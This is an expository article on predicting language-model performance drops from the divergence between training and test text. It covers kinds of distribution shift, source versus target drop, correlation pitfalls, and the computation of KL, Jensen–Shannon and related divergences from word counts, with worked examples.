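# Predicting Performance Drops in Language Models from the Divergence between Training and Test Text

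## Distribution shift in text and how a performance drop is counted

A model that has learned a task from one kind of text usually performs worse on another. Researchers call any difference between the distributions of training and test data a distribution shift. For text, they measure it with divergences, which are statistics that express how different two collections of text are as a single number. They hope to use that number to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose. This would save human work, because a divergence can be computed from the raw text of both collections, while measuring accuracy requires people to work out the right answers for a sample of the new text.

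Suppose a retailer trains a sentiment classifier, a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, on book reviews and then runs it on camera reviews. The book reviews are the source domain, the kind of text the model learned from, and the camera reviews are the target domain, the kind of text it must label. P and Q denote the distributions of source and target text, respectively. A classifier trained on thousands of judgements about plot and prose has little basis for labelling a complaint about a grainy picture. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) illustrated this problem in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* with reviews of kitchen appliances, which use words like "sturdy" or "malfunctioning", and reviews of DVDs, which use words like "thrilling" or "hilarious".

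Nobody has a precise test for where one domain ends and another begins. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* that topic, style, genre and medium can all mark the boundary. With large language models, it is also unclear which text counts as the source. A model learns from a vast pretraining corpus, often then from a smaller fine-tuning set, and may also receive a few worked examples in its prompt, and any of these can be the source. Calderon and colleagues used the fine-tuning set for models they fine-tuned and the prompt examples for models they only prompted. Readers need to know which text was used as P to interpret a divergence figure.

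### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a piece of text and y for the correct answer to it. The source data have a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each text occurs, P(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given text, P(y) is how often each answer occurs overall, and P(x | y) is how often each text occurs among texts whose answer is y. Several works, including *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

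| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each text occurs | The right answer for a given text | Reviewers discuss lenses instead of plots |
| Label shift | The mix of answers | What people write, given the answer | More of the reviews are complaints |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given text | How often each text occurs, in the pure case | A lukewarm review that used to count as positive now counts as negative |

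A text may have more than one right label, since competent annotators disagree. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the label as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the text, whereas much earlier theory assumed a fixed function from text to label. Concept shift is then a change in the label probabilities for a given text.

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) raises the question of why a model does worse under covariate shift, even though the right answers have not changed. The usual explanation is that the model learns only an approximation to P(y | x). Training makes this approximation good where source text is plentiful but leaves it largely unchecked elsewhere, so the model makes more errors when the text shifts towards kinds that were rare in training. By the same reasoning, a change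 in the text that has no bearing on the answer, such as unfamiliar product names, may not lower performance at all.

Label shift is common in real collections. In the large Amazon dataset that Glorot and colleagues used, 12% of the training reviews for books were negative, compared with 16% for cameras and 37% for cell phones. Moving from books to cameras therefore involves a small label shift as well as a change in vocabulary. Researchers often remove this difference deliberately. The smaller benchmark from the same collection has equal numbers of negative and positive reviews in each of its four domains, which makes experiments cleaner but less realistic.

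Concept shift can occur when a word is positive in one domain and negative in another. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Concept shift can also come from new annotation guidelines, the passage of time or a change of task. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of a sentence whose label is negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity. The paper calls this case "label shift", a name that others use for a change in the mix of answers, which they also call prior probability shift. Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends partly on what the model receives. If the input also includes a line stating that the review is about a car, the input is different, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift or disappears.

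A divergence between two unlabelled collections compares only P(x) and Q(x). It measures covariate shift directly, but label shift affects it only by changing how often words occur. Suppose "refund" occurs in 10% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones, whatever the product. If the share of negative reviews rises from 12% to 37%, the share of all reviews containing the word rises from about 2.1% to about 4.3%. The divergence increases even though satisfied and dissatisfied customers write exactly as before, and a reader cannot tell from the divergence alone whether the share of negative reviews or the subject has changed.

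Pure concept shift leaves Q(x) equal to P(x), so any divergence between them is zero no matter how many correct answers have changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure, and notes that some concept shifts also change P(x). Real shifts can combine all three kinds. Even when a divergence detects the change in the text, it can detect a drop in performance "only indirectly", a limit that *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models* notes for such comparisons in general.

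### Source drop and target drop

Suppose the retailer's classifier scores 90 on book reviews held back from training and 80 on camera reviews, a 10-point drop apparently caused by the shift. The retailer then labels some camera reviews and trains a second classifier on them. This one scores only 82 on the same camera test set, so camera reviews are evidently harder to classify than book reviews.

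Calderon and colleagues give the two comparisons separate names:

- Source drop = source model on source − source model on target = 90 − 80 = 10
- Target drop = target model on target − source model on target = 82 − 80 = 2

The source drop always equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference, which is the difference between the two models' scores when each is tested on the domain it was trained on (here 90 − 82 = 8). Eight of the ten points lost here therefore come from a harder test set, and only two from training on a different kind of review.

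Each drop can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. The scores below, except those in the first row, come from a toy example by Calderon and colleagues.

| Source model on source | Source model on target | Target model on target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 82 | 10 | 2 |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
| 80 | 95 | 90 | −15 | −5 |

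A negative target drop means that a model trained on another domain beats the model trained on the target domain. Calderon and colleagues suggest how this might happen. A model trained on elementary mathematics can solve the easy questions in a graduate problem set, while a model trained only on the graduate set may fail to learn even those because the material is too hard. The third row matters more in practice. Performance rises on the new domain, so nobody suspects a problem, yet training on data from that domain would have gained another ten points.

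*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tests detectors of machine-written text on two benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING. Detectors trained on PAN CLEF score above 95 on it, and their scores fall substantially on COLING. But detectors trained on COLING reach only about 80 there, so about 15 points of that fall would remain even if the PAN CLEF detectors matched them. In the other direction, COLING-trained detectors score between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on COLING. Their source drop is therefore close to zero, but their target drop is at least 12 points, measured against the 95 that a PAN CLEF detector achieves.

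When every domain in a study serves as both source and target, the average source drop equals the average target drop, because both use the same in-domain scores. The choice between them matters for single shifts and for studies that test only on deliberately difficult material, where the source drop exaggerates the damage. Label shift can also exaggerate it. Calderon and colleagues normally kept the share of unanswerable questions at 20% in every domain of their question-answering task, then let it vary between 5% and 40%. For RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters), the average drop stayed below half a point, but the worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points. Domains with many unanswerable questions tend to be harder, so moving into one of them looks like a large loss in performance.

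Before the term "target drop" was in use, Glorot and colleagues used a similar measure, the "transfer loss", which is the error of the transferred model minus that of a baseline model trained on the target. They found it unsatisfactory for averaging over domains of unequal difficulty and preferred the ratio of the two errors. A target drop of 2 points raises the error by a ninth when the target model scores 82, but by half when it scores 96.

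Which drop to forecast depends on the decision. An operator who wants to know whether the service will still be good enough cares about the score on the target, and so about the source drop. An operator deciding whether to pay for labelled camera reviews should care about the target drop, since that is roughly how much the labels would improve the score (2 points in the example, not 10). The target drop can be computed only with labelled target data, and most forecasting studies have tried to predict the source drop, although Calderon and colleagues found that divergence predicted the target drop better.

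### Correlation and the accuracy of a forecast

Most of the evidence on divergences comes as correlations. A researcher takes many pairs of domains, computes a divergence d and a drop s for each, and asks how closely the two move together. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where d̄ and s̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree. The square of Pearson's r, written r² or R², is the share of the variation in the drops that a straight line accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 therefore leaves about half the variation unexplained.

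Calderon and colleagues tested models current in 2023 on seven tasks. Among fine-tuned models, the r² between in-domain difference and source drop ranged from 0.27 to 0.96 and exceeded 0.7 in five of the seven tasks. The r² between in-domain difference and target drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.60. The higher values for source drop suggest that a large source drop often reflects a harder domain. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, however, because the source model's score on its own domain enters both quantities, and three unrelated scores with equal spread would already give an r² of 0.25. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a high r² does not mean that the target drop is small. If every pair of domains had a target drop of exactly 15 points, the r² between in-domain difference and source drop would be 1.

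A high correlation between divergence and performance drop does not guarantee an accurate forecast, because adding a constant to every drop, or multiplying every drop by ten, leaves r unchanged. For example, divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits might go with drops of 1, 2 and 3 points in one task and 10, 20 and 30 points in another. Both correlations are perfect, but a line fitted to the first task would predict a drop of 2 points at 0.2 bits in the second, where the actual drop is 20. An accurate forecast needs a line fitted to domains where the drop has already been measured, and that line must also hold for the new domain.

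Even with the right line, predictions typically miss by about σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the drops and r is their correlation with the predictor. In one of Calderon and colleagues' tasks, identifying the sentiment towards each aspect of a product, the source drops of fine-tuned models had a standard deviation of about 7 points. A predictor with an excellent correlation of 0.9 would still miss these drops by about 3 points. In question generation, the target drops had a standard deviation of under half a point, so always guessing the average would be accurate without correlating with the drops.

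Rank correlation is enough for some purposes, such as choosing which of fifteen domains to check by hand first. But it also depends on how far apart the true scores lie, so a weak correlation may mean only that the domains' scores were close together. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, estimated accuracy with models trained or prompted to predict another model's errors. Across fifteen US cities, where accuracy at spotting offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, a predictor using Llama 3.1 8B reached an average rank correlation of 0.63. Across fifteen Amazon product categories, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points, it reached 0.39. The tasks also differ, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But when the researchers artificially widened the gaps by adding errors, the correlation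 rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

### Why forecast without labels

Predicting performance drops is useful in practice because text keeps changing after a model is deployed. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, describe performance drop as endemic in deployed language systems and constantly labelling new test sets as "prohibitively expensive and slow". A forecast would let an operator spend the labelling budget where the model is most likely to be failing, or hold back a release until someone has checked. Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, list such decisions as one of three main uses of divergence measures, along with selecting training data and learning representations that carry over between domains.

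Five kinds of evidence help show whether divergences predict performance drops well enough to be useful. Mathematical theory gives upper limits on the error in the target domain, under stated assumptions. Correlation studies compare divergences with measured drops over many pairs of domains. Prediction tests score forecasts on domains left out of the fitting. Controlled experiments vary the pretraining text and hold the rest of the set-up fixed, which helps to separate the effect of the text from the difficulty of the test. Records of real use show how far the text that people send to deployed models drifts over time, and whether performance changes with it.

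## Computing KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence from word counts

The simplest divergences compare how often each word occurs in two collections of text. They require no neural network, and an analyst computes them in six steps:

1. Tokenise: cut the text into units, usually words.
2. Choose a vocabulary, the list of units to count, and use the same list for both collections.
3. Count how often each unit occurs in each collection.
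4. Normalise: divide each count by the collection's total, so that the frequencies add up to 1. The result is the collection's unigram distribution, the relative frequency of each word regardless of order.
5. Smooth if necessary: assign a small frequency to words that one collection lacks.
6. Compute the divergence.

Researchers carry out these steps differently. In *Leveraging Auxiliary Domain Parallel Data in Intermediate Task Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource Translation*, Nayak, Ranathunga and colleagues (2023) compared training and test sets for machine translation. They split the text into words with NLTK, a Python library for language processing, removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and replaced every number and time of day with a placeholder. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared collections of web text for pretraining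 language models. They standardised the characters, stripped punctuation and split the text at spaces, but kept stop words. They also kept capital letters, because names are informative in many of the benchmarks they studied.

### The two formulas

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the retailer's reviews contain only four different words.

| Word | Book reviews (P) | Camera reviews (Q) | Midpoint (M) |
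|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| story | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| lens | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Kullback and Leibler introduced the KL divergence in 1951. For P measured against Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂[P(w) / Q(w)]

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, and a word with P(w) = 0 adds nothing. The formula has a meaning in data compression. An ideal code spends log₂(1/p) bits on a word of frequency p, so common words get short codes. KL(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per word needed to encode text from P with a code built for Q.

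In the example, "the" adds 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) = 0.161 bits and "story" adds 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.2 bits. The other two words add nothing, so KL(P‖Q) is 0.361 bits.

The opposite direction, KL(Q‖P), corresponds to training on book reviews and testing on camera reviews. Here "lens" adds 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0), which is infinite, because a code built from the book reviews has no codeword for it. Any word that occurs in the target but not in the source makes the whole divergence infinite.

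The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which Lin defined in 1991, avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so neither term can be infinite. In the example, KL(P‖M) is 0.159 bits and KL(Q‖M) is 0.074 bits, which makes JS 0.116 bits. Swapping P and Q doesn't change JS, which is one reason researchers often prefer it.

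The same quantity can be written with entropies, where the entropy H(P) = −Σ P(w) · log₂P(w) is the average number of bits per word under the best possible code for P:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

This gives 1.782 − ½(1.485 + 1.846) = 0.116 bits again.

*Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) gives a more intuitive interpretation of JS. If we choose one of the two collections by tossing a fair coin and then draw a word from it at random, JS is the average amount of information the word provides about which collection it came from. In the example, "lens" identifies the collection, while "good" provides no information about it. The result of a fair coin toss contains 1 bit of information, so JS cannot exceed 1 bit. It reaches that value only when the collections have no words in common.

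Of the total 0.116 bits, "lens" contributes 0.100, "story" 0.012, "the" 0.004 and "good" nothing. A word that occurs in only one collection contributes a number of bits equal to half its relative frequency in that collection. Words missing from one collection can therefore dominate JS, but they cannot make it infinite.

### Smoothing decides the size of an infinite KL

An analyst who wants a finite KL(Q‖P) must give "lens" a nonzero frequency in P, and the choice largely determines the result. If "lens" gets 0.001, and the other frequencies shrink slightly to make room, KL(Q‖P) is about 1.30 bits. If it gets 0.000001, KL(Q‖P) is about 3.29 bits. Each tenfold cut in the assumed frequency adds 0.2 × log₂(10), or about 0.66 bits, even though the reviews stay the same.

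With common smoothing rules, the analyst makes this choice without noticing. Add-one (Laplace) smoothing adds 1 to every count before normalising, so an unseen word gets a frequency of about 0.001 if the source has a thousand words and about 0.000001 if it has a million. In the example, KL(Q‖P) would therefore rise from 1.30 to 3.29 bits merely because the retailer had collected more book reviews with the same mix of words. JS needs no smoothing and barely changes with it. Assigning "lens" a frequency of 0.001 lowers JS from 0.116 to 0.112 bits.

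Smoothing matters much less when the training collection is very large. Kim and colleagues measured unigram cross-entropy (UCE), the average number of bits per word of test text under the training text's word frequencies. UCE equals H(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so for a fixed test set, two training collections differ in UCE by the same amount as they differ in KL divergence. They gave a count of 1 to each benchmark word missing from the training collection and left all other counts unchanged. In samples of roughly 14 billion and 30 billion tokens from two web collections, the missing words made up less than 0.05% of the benchmark text. Each occurrence of a missing word contributed about 34 or 35 bits, but these words were so rare that together they accounted for only 0.010 to 0.015 bits per word of a total UCE of about 11.

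Kim and colleagues also recomputed UCE on smaller samples after changing the smoothing rule. Adding ½ to every count, or not smoothing at all, changed the results by less than 0.003 bits, while the two collections differed by about 0.16 bits. With only a few thousand source reviews, the smoothing rule could change the results more. The share of target text whose words are missing from the source indicates how much smoothing could matter, so it is worth reporting alongside any KL figure.

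### Other choices that change the result

Small changes to the procedure can alter the four-word result by a factor of ten or more.

| Change to the procedure | KL(Q‖P), bits | JS, bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.116 |
| Give "lens" a frequency of 0.001 in P | 1.30 | 0.112 |
| Remove "the" as a stop word | infinite | 0.206 |
| Count only words found in the book reviews | 0.036 | 0.009 |
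| Count "story" and "lens" as one unit | 0.047 | 0.011 |

A vocabulary of four words exaggerates these effects, but each also occurs in real text.

Removing the stop word "the" raises JS divergence from 0.116 to 0.206 bits, because the remaining words differ more between the collections and now make up all of the text. Removing stop words makes sense if the analyst cares about subject matter. But stop words also reflect style. A chatty review and a formal one use "I" and "of" at different rates, and a model may be sensitive to that difference.

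In *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2017) removed stop words and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words across all their domains. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues later did the same when computing KL and JS divergence.

The cut-off keeps most words that identify a subject. *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts* (Altmann, Dias and Gerlach, 2016) lists 318 physics terms, most of which were neither very common nor very rare in physics abstracts. They ranged from "electron", at about one word in a thousand, to "gravitation", which appeared about once in a hundred thousand words and ranked around 2,000th by frequency.

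The cut-off also discards a good deal of text. Altmann and colleagues estimated that it takes around 200,000 different words to cover 99% of the running words in English books. On their fitted curve, the 10,000 most common words cover only about 90%. The other 10% probably accounts for more than a tenth of the divergence, because they also found that rarer words differ more between collections, relative to their frequency. Some of that extra difference is sampling noise, however, so a shorter vocabulary makes the estimate more stable but loses information.

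The analyst must also decide which domains to draw the word list from. If the list contains only words found in the source, "lens" disappears and JS falls to 0.009 bits, which hides nearly all of the shift. Pooling the domains avoids this but favours the largest one. In one of Ruder and colleagues' two datasets, one collection of tweets supplies about 405,000 of the 930,000 words and laptop reviews supply about 32,000, so a word common only in laptop reviews could be too rare overall to make the list.

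When Kim and colleagues converted all text to lower case, UCE fell by about 0.32 bits because pairs such as "The" and "the" merged. The gap between the two web collections narrowed only slightly, from 0.157 to 0.147 bits on one group of benchmarks. Giving extra weight to words that occur in few documents widened the gap to 0.235 bits. The collections stayed in the same order under every variant. Preprocessing changes can therefore make raw values incomparable without changing the rankings.

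**Words or subwords.** Language models usually read subword tokens, fragments such as "malfunction" and "ing". Counting these keeps the vocabulary small and leaves few units unseen. But different models split the same text differently, so the divergence depends on the tokeniser as well as the text. Kim and colleagues chose whole words for this reason. Splitting text into words at spaces does not work for Chinese or Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, and it works poorly for languages that build very long words.

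**Single words, pairs or triples.** Counts of single words (unigrams) ignore word order. "The story is good, not bad" and "The story is bad, not good" have identical unigram distributions, so their divergence is zero. Counting adjacent pairs (bigrams) or triples (trigrams) captures some of the difference but requires far more text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion triples, while a text of 100,000 words contains at most 99,999 pairs. Most possible pairs therefore never appear, and many of the others appear only once.

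One remedy is to fall back on single-word frequencies where counts are thin. In one experiment with triples, Kim and colleagues estimated the probability of a word w after a two-word context c as

P(w | c) = [N(c, w) + β · π(w)] / [N(c) + β]

where N(c, w) is how often w follows c, N(c) is how often c occurs, π(w) is the overall frequency of w, and β sets the weight of π(w). If c never occurs, the estimate is simply π(w). If c is common, the actual counts dominate. The result depends on β, so counting triples adds another smoothing choice.

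**Hashing.** Some systems avoid storing millions of word pairs by using a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each word or pair to one of a limited number of buckets. They then count the items in each bucket. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 buckets for single words and pairs when they reproduced an earlier data-selection method. Unrelated items can land in the same bucket, which can lower the measured divergence but not raise it. If "story" and "lens" share a bucket, their combined frequency is 0.2 in P and 0.3 in Q, and JS drops from 0.116 to 0.011 bits. KL(Q‖P) becomes finite only because the word missing from P now shares a bucket with a word that P contains.

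Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the example's JS is 0.116 bits or 0.081 nats, and the maximum is 1 bit or 0.693 nats. Some software returns the square root of JS, which would be 0.341 when JS is in bits. A JS value published without units could therefore be any of these three quantities.

### Sampling noise

Two samples from the same source almost never have exactly the same word frequencies, so the JS divergence computed between them is above zero on average, even though the true divergence is zero. The same sampling error also inflates the JS divergence computed between different sources.

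A short calculation gives its approximate size. When two distributions are close, a word of true frequency p adds about (p̂ − q̂)²/(8p) nats to JS, where p̂ and q̂ are its frequencies in the two samples. If each sample consists of n independently drawn words, the average squared difference is 2p(1 − p)/n. Substituting this and summing over K different words gives

expected JS ≈ (K − 1) / (4n) nats

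Two samples of 100,000 words drawn from the same distribution over a 10,000-word vocabulary have an expected Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits, because of sampling noise. For a vocabulary of K words and samples of n₁ and n₂ words, the expected value is approximately (K − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the samples start at equal size, adding only source text can therefore reduce this noise by at most half.

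The formula holds when every word in the vocabulary occurs many times. In real text, many words are rare, and a word that occurs in neither sample contributes nothing, so the formula usually gives an approximate upper bound. Words that occur only a few times per sample can contribute up to about a fifth more than it predicts.

The formula fails for the full vocabulary of English. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann, 2015) took the frequencies of 4.6 million different words from Google's database of books. For samples of 100,000 words, the formula would predict about 17 bits of noise, although JS cannot exceed 1. When pairs of samples of about that size were both drawn from this distribution, the average JS was about 0.1 bits, still well above the 0.036 bits for a 10,000-word vocabulary. For an artificial distribution with few rare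 items, the average was about 0.001 bits.

Collecting more text reduces the noise slowly because real vocabularies keep growing as the text gets longer. If the vocabulary were fixed, ten times as much text would eventually cut the noise tenfold. In large samples, the frequency of the r-th most common word falls roughly as r^(−γ), a form of Zipf's law, and Gerlach and colleagues showed that the noise then falls as n^(−1 + 1/γ). With γ = 1.77, their value for English books, a tenfold reduction takes about 200 times as much text. When they compared books from different years, noise still made up about 10% of the measured JS, even with around a billion words per year. More sophisticated estimates of entropy lowered the noise but did not generally make it shrink faster as the text grew.

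Estimates from small samples are much worse. One of Ruder and colleagues' domains, a set of sarcastic tweets, has only 1,219 words, far too few to estimate the frequencies of 10,000 different words. Shade and Altmann found that for short texts, measures computed on embeddings, the lists of numbers neural networks use to represent text, worked better than word frequencies.

Unequal sample sizes especially distort measures that record only which words occur, such as the Jaccard distance, the share of the combined vocabulary found in only one of the two texts. A longer text contains more distinct words, so two texts of unequal length from the same source have a Jaccard distance above zero no matter how long both are. Jensen–Shannon divergence was robust to differences in length in Shade and Altmann's numerical tests.

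Another way to reduce noise is to give rare words less weight. The entropy in the JS formula belongs to a family with a parameter α:

H_α(P) = [Σ P(w)^α − 1] / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy measured in nats. Gerlach and colleagues recommended α = 2 as a practical choice, because the noise then falls as 1/n even in real text. The divergence simplifies to ¼ Σ[P(w) − Q(w)]², or 0.015 in the four-word example. However, it then depends almost entirely on the most common words. Altmann and colleagues found that at α = 2 the 100 most frequent words contribute 99% of the sum of P(w)². Because the measure is so insensitive to rarer words, it could miss most of a change of subject.

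### The split-half check

Whether 0.036 bits of noise matters depends on how far apart real collections are. Kim and colleagues computed JS divergence, without smoothing the counts, between four collections of English web text used for pretraining. Each sample had 8.5 billion tokens, except the one from OpenWebText, which had 1.27 billion.

| JS, bits | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
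| FineWeb-Edu | *0.0002* | 0.0506 | 0.0447 | 0.0557 |
| DCLM | 0.0506 | *0.0003* | 0.0325 | 0.0228 |
| C4 | 0.0447 | 0.0325 | *0.0002* | 0.0380 |
| OpenWebText | 0.0557 | 0.0228 | 0.0380 | *0.0015* |

The divergences between collections range from 0.023 to 0.056 bits. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, differs most from the others. With samples of only 100,000 words and a 10,000-word vocabulary, two samples of the same collection could appear further apart than DCLM and OpenWebText really are.

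To rule this out, Kim and colleagues split each collection into two halves with no text in common and computed the JS divergence between them (values in italics). Both halves come from the same source, so any divergence between them is noise. This noise floor ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0015 bits and was highest for OpenWebText, the smallest sample. The smallest divergence between collections was 15 times the highest floor, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

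The check works at any scale and does not depend on the formula. To estimate the noise floor, an analyst with two sets of reviews can split each set at random, compute JS between its halves with the same vocabulary and preprocessing as in the full comparison, and repeat this for several random splits. Each half has only half the text, so the floor somewhat overstates the noise in the full comparison, which makes the check conservative.

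Splitting by whole documents is better than splitting by individual words. A review that mentions a lens once is likely to mention it again, so its words are not independent draws, and the noise is larger than the formula predicts. Shuffling individual words removes this clustering and makes the floor too low.

When the two collections differ greatly in size, a test from Gerlach and colleagues may work better. The analyst pools the two sets of word frequencies, repeatedly draws pairs of samples of the original sizes from the pool, and records how often their JS is at least as large as the measured value. If this happens often, there is no good evidence that the sources differ. The test draws words independently, so for clustered text, shuffling whole documents between the two collections is safer.

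Nayak and colleagues' figures show why each study needs its own floor. The JS between their training and test sets from the same domain was 0.10 for government documents and for the Bible, and 0.15 for news from the Indian prime minister's website. Between sets from different sources, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.58. Yet their two sets of Bible verses were further apart than any two web collections in Kim and colleagues' table. Nayak and colleagues' test sets had only 1,000 sentences each and excluded stop words, both of which tend to raise JS. A divergence of 0.10 bits could therefore be mostly noise in one study and larger than any real difference in another.

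## Why symmetric measures are preferred and what they leave out

Researchers who compare collections of text often choose JS over KL. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba gave three typical reasons in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares language models' predictions before and after reinforcement learning. JS is symmetric, so researchers don't have to choose a direction. It is bounded, so extreme values cannot dominate an average. It also stays defined when one distribution gives zero probability to something that the other allows. Researchers who cluster or map domains also use JS because its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. However, a symmetric measure cannot show how a performance drop changes when the training and test text are swapped, as it usually does.

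### What a finite, bounded measure hides

Zeros are common in language data. Lee's *Measures of Distributional Similarity* cites a count in which 12% of the word pairs in one quarter of a million-word collection never occurred in the other three quarters. The Qwen team created more zeros by keeping only each model's most likely tokens. Any token that only one model kept could have made an average KL infinite, but not an average JS.

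The upper limit is 1 bit when the midpoint M gives both collections equal weight. Some analysts instead weight them by length, an option described in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020), which lowers the limit. With a 90:10 weighting, two collections that share no words have a JS of 0.469 bits.

Because JS is bounded, it is also insensitive to how rare a rare word is. Cutting the assumed frequency of "lens" in the book reviews a thousandfold added about 2 bits to KL(Q‖P) but barely changed JS. Whether this matters depends on how the model is scored. A language model's loss has no upper limit, because it keeps rising as the model assigns less probability to a word that occurs. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a bounded measure may suit it better. But JS is 1 bit for every pair of collections with no words in common, so it can't rank those pairs.

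### Symmetry does not make a divergence finite

The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of KL in both directions:

J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

It is symmetric, but it is infinite whenever either term is, so a single word missing from one collection makes it useless.

Conversely, a divergence can be finite without being symmetric. Lee's skew divergence mixes a little of the target into the source before computing KL:

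skew(P, Q) = KL(Q ‖ αP + (1 − α)Q)

Lee used α = 0.99. The mixture contains every word of Q, and each occurrence of a word missing from P contributes log₂[1/(1 − α)], or 6.64 bits. The analyst still has to choose α, and the skew divergence from book to camera reviews is 1.10 bits at α = 0.99 but 1.76 bits at α = 0.999. Unlike KL with add-one smoothing, though, skew divergence doesn't grow with the number of book reviews.

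The Rényi divergence is a generalisation of KL with its own parameter α:

Rényi(Q‖P) = log₂[Σ Q(w)^α · P(w)^(1 − α)] / (α − 1)

Rényi divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1. For α between 0 and 1, it is finite as long as the collections share at least one word. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used α = 0.99, which gives results very close to KL when no words are missing. In the reviews, however, the missing word "lens" raises the divergence to 31.9 bits and accounts for almost all of it, so a finite value can still be too extreme to average with others.

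| Measure | Symmetric | Upper limit, bits | Train on books, test on cameras | Train on cameras, test on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | No | None | infinite | 0.361 |
| Jeffreys | Yes | None | infinite | infinite |
| Skew, α = 0.99 | No | 6.64 | 1.10 | 0.356 |
| Rényi, α = 0.99 | No | None | 31.9 | 0.361 |
| JS | Yes | 1 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Lee introduced the skew divergence because one word can be a good substitute for another without the reverse being true. "Fruit" may be the best substitute for "apple", while "apple" is a poor substitute for "fruit". Lee tested several measures on verbs and their objects from 1988 news reports. The task was to decide which of two similarly common verbs had appeared with a given noun, based on the verbs used with the most similar nouns. The skew divergence reduced errors by an average of 4% compared with JS. This is evidence that the direction of a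 comparison can be informative, although the test compared individual words and not whole domains.

Some papers use the name JS for a different measure. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde, 2018) defines JS as ½[KL(A‖B) + KL(B‖A)], which is half the Jeffreys divergence. *Evaluation of the Impact of Low-Emission Zone* (2020), a study of traffic restrictions in Madrid, gives the same definition. The error is easy to miss in Barnes and colleagues' work because they counted only words that all their domains shared, so no zeros made the result infinite. Their table of "divergences" also gives 1.000 for each domain compared with itself, so the figures must be similarities, and readers cannot tell which formula produced them. The documentation of *ELKI* (2019), a data analysis library, adds to the confusion by calling twice JS the "Jeffrey divergence".

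According to *A Note on Bound for Jensen-Shannon Divergence by Jeffreys* (2014), Lin's original paper showed that JS is at most a quarter of the Jeffreys divergence, so half of Jeffreys is at least double the true JS. JS also cannot exceed 1 bit, so a paper that reports a higher value has used a different formula.

### The square root of JS is a metric, but JS is not

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical items, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommend JS partly because it is "a formal metric", but they correctly state in their appendix that the square root of JS is the metric.

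Suppose that "lens" makes up 10%, 20% and 30% of the words in three collections, and that the analyst counts all other words as one unit. JS is 0.014 bits between the first and second collections, 0.010 between the second and third, and 0.047 between the first and third. The first two values add up to 0.024, about half the third, so JS breaks the triangle inequality. The square roots of JS satisfy the inequality here, since the first two add up to 0.218 and the third is 0.216. *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* uses the same three distributions to show that the Jeffreys divergence also breaks the inequality.

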